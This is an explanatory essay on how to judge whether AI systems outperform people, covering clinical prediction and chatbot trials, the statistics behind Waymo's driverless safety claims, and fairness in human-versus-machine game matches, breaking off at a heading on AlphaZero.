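In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of Epic's sepsis prediction model, using nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen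 patient who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

Some of the difference arises because Epic defined sepsis using billing codes and the researchers did not. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are too imprecise to matter to a hospital or its patients. The fall from 0.76 or more to 0.63 therefore reflects both a loss in performance and a change in what the model had to predict.

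Hospital workflow had also made the model look better than it was. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study that counted only the scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. On those scores, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. A score that rises because a doctor is already worried looks like a good prediction in past records, but it gives the doctor no new information on the ward.

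Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, and the model exceeded that range at two of the four sites.

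The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases it could score:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Specificity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

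False alarms occurred for 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis, compared with 12% of Oregon's. Yet a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct, because sepsis was much rarer there. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. If those patients are counted as missed, the model caught 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

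### Members of the public with a chatbot

Unlike the sepsis model, which reads a hospital record, a chatbot depends on what its user types. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues compared AI alone, people with AI, and people with whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. The study had no clinician comparison group. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

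Given the whole scenario, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People who used these models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than people without a chatbot, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time. Their users were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without a chatbot.

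The transcripts show where the 60 points went. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models, so the loss splits into two parts:

94.9 − 34.5 = (94.9 − 68.6) + (68.6 − 34.5) = 26.3 + 34.1

About 26 points were lost before the model named the right condition, largely because users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message lacked important information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The other 34 points were lost when the model mentioned a relevant condition but the user did not include it in the final answer.

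The models were partly to blame for that. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in the users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so the users were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. Someone without medical training has little basis for choosing. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

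Getting the important facts out of a patient is normally the doctor's job. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's first words and a usable description of the case. It cites an older study by Hampton and colleagues in which the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients.

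Bean and colleagues also replaced the human users with language models that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and had difficulty with different scenarios. Developers therefore can't rely on simulated patients to find these problems.

The participants were acting out a script, so this is also laboratory evidence, though with real users. People who are actually in pain may describe it better, or worse if they are frightened.

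### Clinicians with AI

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients without a doctor. Its AI Consult tool, built on GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed their patients for 14 days in the spring and summer of 2025. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone.

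Treatment failed for slightly more patients in the AI group (2.2%) than in the other (2.0%), but after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a mistake. The raw and adjusted results probably differ because of another difference in the mix of patients. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. The estimate favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics.

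Even after adjustment, chance could explain the result, because the estimates ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

The officers often did not fully follow the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the panel judged their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6%. Their written diagnoses and treatment plans were better with AI, but the officers could copy the tool's wording into their notes, so part of that improvement may be only in the notes.

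One of Penda's clinical officers, identified as Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A trial that counts treatment failures within 14 days could overlook this benefit, because a child sent home with the defect may seem well for longer than that. But one anecdote can't show how often the tool helps catch such defects, or how often it sends healthy children to specialists. The trial also took place at clinics that already audited their officers' work, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI may help more where care is worse.

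An officially approved tool may not make clinicians more accurate. Prof. Valmed, a language model for doctors, received the European Union's safety certification in March 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on the ALLIANCE trial, in which 82 physicians in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three written cases of rheumatic or related disease. Half could use Prof. Valmed. According to the trial's registry entry on Syfrah, the others could use any resource except language models, so they had their usual references, unlike the doctors in Microsoft's first test.

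Looking things up helped physicians both with and without the Prof. Valmed software, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). The share of cases in which their leading diagnosis was correct rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% without it. Physicians using the software took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others.

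Prof. Valmed alone also scored 33.3%. In Bean's study, the model's knowledge did not reach users, but here the software had no advantage to pass on. The doctors nevertheless trusted it. With its help, their average confidence was 57%, 24 points above their accuracy, compared with a gap of 17 points before they used it. Three unusual cases are too few to show how the software would perform with ordinary patients, and the time it saves is valuable only if accuracy holds up with them.

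A different trial in the same specialty, by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, had the opposite result. Medical students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the students with conventional resources.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Mammography is the best example of medical AI working as well in the clinic as laboratory tests suggested it would. In a British laboratory comparison that AuntMinnie describes, 552 human readers and a commercial AI program judged the same sets of mammograms, in which 70 of 240 breasts had cancer. The program's AUC was 0.93 and the readers' was 0.88, a difference that chance could explain. This suggested that AI working alone was about as good as one human reader.

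The Swedish trial, MASAI, tested whether AI could help radiologists in a working screening programme. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software from another company scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious spots. The trial therefore compared clinicians using AI with a larger number of clinicians working without it.

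*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. AI-supported screening had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and both had a specificity of 98.5%. AI-supported screening also found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

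The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Headlines reported this as a 12% reduction, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the result met that standard but does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

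The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and that there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. If all 76 extra cancers would have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, but they fell by about 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have caused symptoms later, in which case finding them early may help, or never, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. The trial results don't yet show which, although there were fewer invasive and fewer large interval cancers with AI.

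Human performance also changed between the laboratory and the clinic. In the British test, the readers' specificity was 76%, so they would have called back 24% of healthy breasts for further examination. In the Swedish programme, radiologists called back 1.5% of healthy women. The two figures come from different countries and were counted differently. The test cases were also specially selected, and readers who expect many cancers are likely to call back more cases. Comparing an AI's specificity in the Swedish programme with the readers' 76% would greatly exaggerate the AI's lead.

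MASAI avoided several problems that other tools had. Screening units take mammograms in a standard way, and patients don't have to describe anything. The software fitted into a routine in which radiologists already read every image, and no woman received an all-clear based on AI alone.

### Would a newer model or a better interface have done better?

Defenders of AI often object that a disappointing trial tested an old model. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and Penda used GPT-4o, though stronger models were available by the time the results came out. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound, but they doubt that better scores on medical tests will carry over to real users.

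The sepsis model's history shows that the objection can be right. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's tools that found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that the studies had mostly tested its first-generation models, and the results from the four health systems support that reply.

How much a newer model could help depends on where the loss occurs. In Bean's study, a model that asked better questions might recover some of the 26 points lost before the model named the right condition. In Nairobi, experts already approved of 92% of the advice in red alerts, so a better model had little room to improve it. The larger problem was that officers often did not fully follow the advice.

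Newer models are not better at every task. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on choosing between emergency care, ordinary care and self-care in 45 cases. The best model, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and accuracy did not improve overall from older to newer models. Those models are now out of date, so the result is weak evidence about today's models.

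The interface can matter as much as the model. *Tool to Teammate* reports an experiment in which 70 clinicians used a system where they and the AI each made a diagnosis independently. The AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who gave their diagnosis first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, compared with 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. These gains were larger than physicians got from plain access to GPT-4 in the earlier diagnostic study, though clinicians using the system still did no better than the AI alone.

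A badly designed test can also make AI look worse than it is. One study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical chatbot, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated parts of that work and found that changing only the required answer format could raise a model's accuracy on a single case from 0% to 100%. Forcing the model to pick a letter from A to D caused some of the failures.

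These objections are good reasons to run a new trial. But until someone tests the newer model or interface with real patients, the case for it rests on laboratory evidence, as the case for the disappointing version once did. The disappointing result also still applies to anyone using the older version. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model.

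## What does it take to show that a driverless car is safer than a human driver?

In Microsoft's first diagnostic test, 21 doctors stood in for the medical profession. In driving, there is far more evidence about humans, while each automated system has a short record. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2024 and 39,345 people died on the roads, or 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. The worst crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive for years without producing enough data to show whether it avoids them better or worse than people do. Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo has now driven far enough to show a large reduction in injuries on city streets, but not far enough to show the same for deaths.

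### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles and nobody dies. Its true death rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *p*, the chance of *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for very small *p* is almost exactly e^(−*pn*). To find the highest rate that is still believable, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

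e^(−*pn*) = 0.05

*pn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if no events occur in *n* miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate per mile is about 3/*n*. A fleet with no deaths in 100 million miles has therefore shown only that its death rate is probably below 3 per 100 million miles, a bound two and a half times the human rate.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy institute, used the same reasoning in *Driving to Safety* to work out how far a fleet would have to drive. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The 2024 rate was higher, at 1.20, which makes the human record easier to beat and lowers the requirement to about 250 million miles.

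By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. At the national rate, about 3.3 people would have died over that distance. Zero deaths would be just enough to show at the 5% significance level that Waymo is safer, since human drivers would have about a 4% chance of matching that record, but they would have a 16% chance of causing one death or fewer, so a single death would make the result inconclusive. Waymo does not report deaths separately, and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result in the areas where it drives.

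The zero-death test is also the easiest one. Real fleets have crashes, and Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles it would take to answer harder questions:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
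| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row comes from this formula, where *h* is the human rate and *a* is the fleet's true rate:

*n* = *a* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *a*))²

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5%, and the 0.842 limits the risk of missing a real advantage to 20%. Because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, small advantages take a very large number of miles to prove. A fleet with 5% fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive 215 billion miles.

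A large safety advantage takes far fewer miles to show. If a fleet truly had 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, about 525 million miles would probably be enough. Human drivers would average 6.3 deaths over that distance and would have two or fewer only 5% of the time, while the safer fleet would have two or fewer 87% of the time. Waymo has driven about half that distance.

Scanlon and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, object to Kalra and Paddock's use of deaths per mile. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate divides that death by the miles of both cars. If one of the cars belongs to a robotaxi fleet, the fleet's rate divides the same death by the fleet's miles alone. A fleet that drove just like human drivers would therefore look more dangerous than they do. Counting vehicles in fatal crashes for both humans and the fleet would raise the human rate and reduce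 the miles needed to show that the fleet is safer.

Waymo also relies on simulation while it accumulates miles on the road. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is laboratory evidence, and it depends on how realistically the other simulated road users behave.

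### Waymo's record so far

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison covers 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

| Crashes with | Human benchmark | Waymo | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
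|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.01–0.15 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 0.18 | 0.15–0.21 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 0.18 | 0.15–0.23 |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. A ratio of 0.18 means 82% fewer crashes. The intervals here come from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. They account for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the human benchmark, which is treated as exact.

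The latest peer-reviewed version is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers. It covers the first 56.7 million miles, and the newer figures use the same methods on nearly five times that distance.

Waymo's advantage varies a great deal by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. But they had 88 rear-end injury crashes compared with 169, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total and about a sixth of the human total. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, and even a perfect driver can't always avoid being hit from behind.

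### Adjusting the human benchmark

Most of the work in comparing driverless cars with human drivers goes into estimating the human crash rate. Driverless car companies must tell the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), about any contact that causes damage or injury. Human drivers often settle minor damage, such as a dented bumper, between themselves without calling the police. Comparing all of a company's reports with police records would therefore make its cars look far worse than they are.

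To account for unreported crashes, Waymo focuses on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which are harder to leave out of the records, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates never reach the police. If 32% are missing, the true number is the reported number divided by 0.68, or 47% more. Without that correction, the human benchmark in the table would be 696 injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and the rate in these cities may differ. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so if some of those also go unreported, the comparison slightly understates Waymo's reduction.

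The comparison also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. In 2022 the police recorded 5.9 million crashes in the United States, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts how often its own cars crash, so its rate is comparable to the 3.3 figure. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles, but that rate counts crashes rather than vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with it would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

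The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven only limited miles, so the result applies to surface streets. Waymo also weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive. If 10% of its miles are in one part of a city, the crash rate in that part makes up 10% of the benchmark. When Waymo expanded from its first test area in San Francisco to a commercial service across the county, its cars spent more time on crowded streets, and the weighting raised the benchmark to more than 30% above the county average.

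Two of the cities show how much location matters. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, which is not a large difference. Its reported reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

Some differences remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, but public mileage data are yearly averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. Its cars also drive many miles empty, with no occupant to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer, but the empty miles could still have a small effect on the injury rate.

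### An independent count

Waymo's employees wrote its comparisons, but the company publishes the crash and mileage data that outsiders need to check them. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, released an analysis of Waymo's driving from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the main result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

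IIHS's overall result agrees with Waymo's in direction, but the pattern across cities differs. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), IIHS found a crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. Of those three cities, San Francisco therefore has the smallest reduction in IIHS's analysis, but it has the largest reduction in injury crashes in Waymo's. The benchmark may not be the only cause, because the two analyses cover different years and IIHS counted crashes in general while Waymo counted injuries. Still, this disagreement is a reason to distrust any single percentage for a single city.

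IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers. According to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek, IIHS attributed this to the small number of miles driven there. Waymo later reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin, based on 21 million miles.

The same summary lists several limits of the data. About half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes, and lower speeds make crashes milder. Waymo's cars were empty for nearly half of their miles. Waymo also had a larger share of its crashes in the dark than human drivers did. That could be because the cars see less well at night or because robotaxis do more of their driving then, and the share of crashes alone doesn't show which.

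*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports automated driving crashes to NHTSA, because most of them don't publish their mileage. Intersection crashes could make up a smaller share of a company's total because its cars handle intersections well or because they crash more often elsewhere. The study helps identify where automated cars have trouble, but it cannot establish whether they crash less often than human drivers.

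### Do miles from old software count?

Waymo repeatedly changes its software and hardware, and the 271.3 million miles include all the versions it has run without a human driver. A sceptic can argue that each update creates a new driver whose record starts at zero, just as a new taxi driver doesn't inherit the record of the one they replaced.

If each software version had to be judged only on its own miles, nobody could show that a robotaxi prevents deaths. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, one version would need about 15 months to reach 250 million miles, and the company would probably replace it before then. There is also no agreed rule for when a software change creates a new version.

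Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent, that splitting them up weakens the statistics, and that researchers who study automatic braking routinely group systems from several manufacturers. It also tests every new version before release. More than a third of all its miles date from those six months in 2026, which supports the first point.

The older miles may even make the current cars look worse than they are. An example on Waymo's page uses an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, 71% fewer than the human benchmark. The total is now 80 crashes in 271.3 million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark. The 200 million or so miles added in between had 46 crashes, about 86% fewer than the benchmark. If Waymo counted crashes the same way both times, its cars have improved, and the 82% average understates how well they have driven recently.

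But an average over all miles would also hide a bad update. Suppose that in the last 10 million miles, new software had made Waymo's cars as dangerous as human drivers. They would have had about 38 injury crashes over those miles instead of 7, but the overall reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would fall only from 82% to 79%.

Scanlon and colleagues recommend publishing results for several periods, including a rolling window of recent miles, in which a jump from 7 crashes to 38 would be obvious. They also suggest fixing the periods before looking at the results, so that a company can't pick the ones that make its cars look safest.

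How much a new software version must rely on evidence from older versions depends on the kind of crash. In 1.7 million miles on these streets, human drivers would have about six injury crashes, and cars as safe as Waymo's average would have about one. Two or fewer would be enough to rule out a human-level rate with 95% confidence. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo's whole fleet drove that far in about three days, so the company can compare a new version's injury crash rate with that of human drivers using almost no data from older versions. It takes longer to tell whether the new version is slightly worse than the old one. For deaths, Waymo has to assume that a version that causes no more injuries than the last one also causes no more deaths. That is plausible, but a software fault could cause rare, severe crashes without much effect on the number of ordinary ones.

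### Which human driver?

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and people in 20-year-old cars. Critics of such benchmarks argue that a robotaxi should have to be safer than a sober, attentive driver, since society already expects people to drive that way. Waymo replies that its comparison is meant to show whether roads get safer when its cars join existing traffic, which includes drunk drivers.

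A crash rate for sober drivers is also hard to calculate, because nobody records who was sober on the trips that ended safely, so the number of miles sober drivers travel is unknown. Scanlon and colleagues describe how the researcher Noah Goodall worked around this. Studies that put cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars show how much more likely a crash is when a driver is drunk, tired or distracted. Goodall used those differences in risk to scale the average crash rate down to that of a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious.

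The effect of a car's equipment is easier to study, because insurers know the age of the cars they cover. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with drivers of recent cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86% and 90% fewer.

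Those percentages imply that drivers of newer cars were better than average. If Waymo had 8 injury claims for every 100 by average drivers, and 10 for every 100 by drivers of newer cars, then drivers of newer cars had about 80 for every 100 by average drivers. That reduction of about 20% is real, but much smaller than Waymo's 92%.

An earlier insurance study found no injury claims over Waymo's first 3.8 million miles. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.8 claims per million miles, though Waymo says on its page that the cars "completely eliminated" such claims. Over 25.3 million miles, the reduction turned out to be 92%.

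A rough calculation shows how large the combined effect of these objections could be. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. The calculation assumes that the same shares apply to injury crashes and that no crash involves more than one of these factors, so a model driver would avoid 53.5% of crashes. The changes in the table are cumulative.

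| Change to the human benchmark | Human injury crashes over Waymo's miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported injuries | 696 | 74% |
| No drunk, distracted or tired drivers | 324 | 43% |
| Only newer cars | 259 | 29% |

The last row is deliberately biased against Waymo. Some injuries do go unreported. Some drunk drivers are also distracted or tired, so the 53.5% counts them twice, and sober drivers still get hit by drunk ones. People in newer cars may also drink and drive less, in which case the corrections in the last two rows partly overlap. Even so, Waymo has fewer injury crashes, with an interval of 18% to 39% fewer. The choice of human driver greatly changes the size of Waymo's advantage, but probably doesn't reverse it on city streets.

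For a robotaxi passenger, the most relevant comparison may be with the Uber or Lyft driver whom the robotaxi would replace, rather than with an average or ideal driver. The robotaxi company Cruise used a ride-hail benchmark after its first million driverless miles. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* describes the research behind it, in which the University of Michigan and partners studied 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in a city. Waymo says it can't do the same for its full range of outcomes because no public source records both the crashes and the miles of ride-hail drivers.

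### Supervised miles, disengagements and Tesla

Companies test self-driving cars with a human driver on board before they remove the driver. From 2009 to 2015, Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. Trained operators sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, so this record measures the software and the operator together.

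Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the operator catches 99 out of 100. The car then crashes once every million miles, but without the operator it would crash 100 times as often. A supervised record can therefore be very good even when the software alone is very bad. The record doesn't show how safe the software is on its own unless someone also counts the mistakes that the operator caught.

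Disengagement counts are one attempt to measure how safe a driverless car is. A disengagement happens when the software hands over control or the operator takes it, and California required companies testing there to report them. But a nervous operator takes over more often than a relaxed one, and a company that tests on empty suburban roads will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in the centre of San Francisco. Many takeovers also don't prevent an accident. Google tried to work out afterwards what would have happened if the operator had done nothing, which is more informative than the raw count but relies on the company's own simulation. Disengagement counts also can't be compared with a human rate, because a person driving alone has nobody to hand over to.

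Tesla's best-known safety figures are also for supervised driving. The company publishes the average distance between crashes for cars whose owners are using its driver-assistance software, and compares it with a national average. The owner must watch the road and take over when necessary, so the figure describes a person working with software, like the Swedish radiologists who read mammograms with AI. It may be good evidence that the combination is safe, but it can't show that the car would be safe with nobody at the wheel.

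Even as a comparison of assisted with unassisted driving, the figure has problems that Waymo's adjustments are meant to avoid. Teslas are newer than the average American car. Owners decide when to switch the software on, and they are more likely to do so on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile. A fairer benchmark would be similar cars on the same roads with the software switched off.

Crash reports to NHTSA are not enough to show that a driverless car is safer than a human driver. The regulator requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Most reports about driver-assistance systems involve Teslas, for example, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. As of December 2025, Scanlon and colleagues knew of no company except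 Waymo that had released crash and mileage data detailed enough for researchers to calculate a rate.

Some of Tesla's robotaxis drive with nobody supervising from inside the car. IIHS did not include them in its study, and by late July 2026 they had covered only about 380,000 miles this way, according to 快科技. On Waymo's benchmark for Austin, where Tesla started its service, human drivers have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.2 in 380,000. Human drivers would have no injury crashes over that distance 29% of the time. By the rule of three, if Tesla's robotaxis also had none, that would show only that their rate was below 7.9 per million, more than twice the human rate. Tesla would need about 920,000 driverless miles without an injury crash to show that its robotaxis are at least as safe as the average driver there, and more if they had even one.

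## Have machines beaten human champions at games on equal terms?

Comparing players at games is easier in one respect than comparing drivers, because both players follow the same written rules and nobody has to estimate who won. Programs have beaten champions at chess, Go and the video game Dota 2, but nobody outside the developers' teams had been able to study those programs before the matches. When people later had time to study such programs, they found ways to beat some of them. A 2026 benchmark tested people and AI on games new to both, and the AI's score depended heavily on how much it could remember between moves.

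### Seven dimensions of fairness

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, reviewed the best-known matches between people and programs and sorted the complaints about them into seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What would have to be equal |
|---|---|
| Input | The information each side gets, and its form |
| Output | The available actions, and their speed and precision |
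| Experience | Time spent playing this game and similar ones |
| Knowledge | Access to material that others compiled, such as tables of chess openings |
| Compute | Computing power, measured in energy, positions examined or money |
| Psychological | Exposure to fear, stress and tiredness |
| Common sense | Knowledge from outside the game, for example that dragons are dangerous |

People usually have the advantage in common sense, but only they get scared or tired. When two people compete, organisers regulate input and output, for example with weight classes and drug bans, and treat most other differences as skill. Chess fans admire a grandmaster who has memorised more openings than anyone else, but many of them think it unfair for a program to have a database of openings. Canaan and colleagues conclude that no match can be fair on all seven dimensions, but the list still helps identify which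 advantages mattered in a particular match.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Differences in input and output hardly mattered, because both sides had the full position and minutes to choose a move. Differences in access to knowledge mattered more, because Deep Blue could look up openings and endgames in its database during play, which tournament rules forbid people to do.

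The two sides also prepared differently. IBM's team could study Kasparov's published games, and it prepared openings to use against him, although none of that preparation came up in the match. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, but he had no recent games by the new version to study, and he argued that IBM should have made some available.

The match was also very short, at six games. Deep Blue won two, Kasparov won one, and three were draws. If the two had been equally strong, Deep Blue would still have won at least two of three decisive games half the time. The result showed that a machine could play at a champion's level, but not that this machine was better than Kasparov. IBM declined a rematch and retired Deep Blue. Chess programs have since improved so much that no grandmaster has a realistic chance against a good one running on a laptop.

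### AlphaZero against Stockfish

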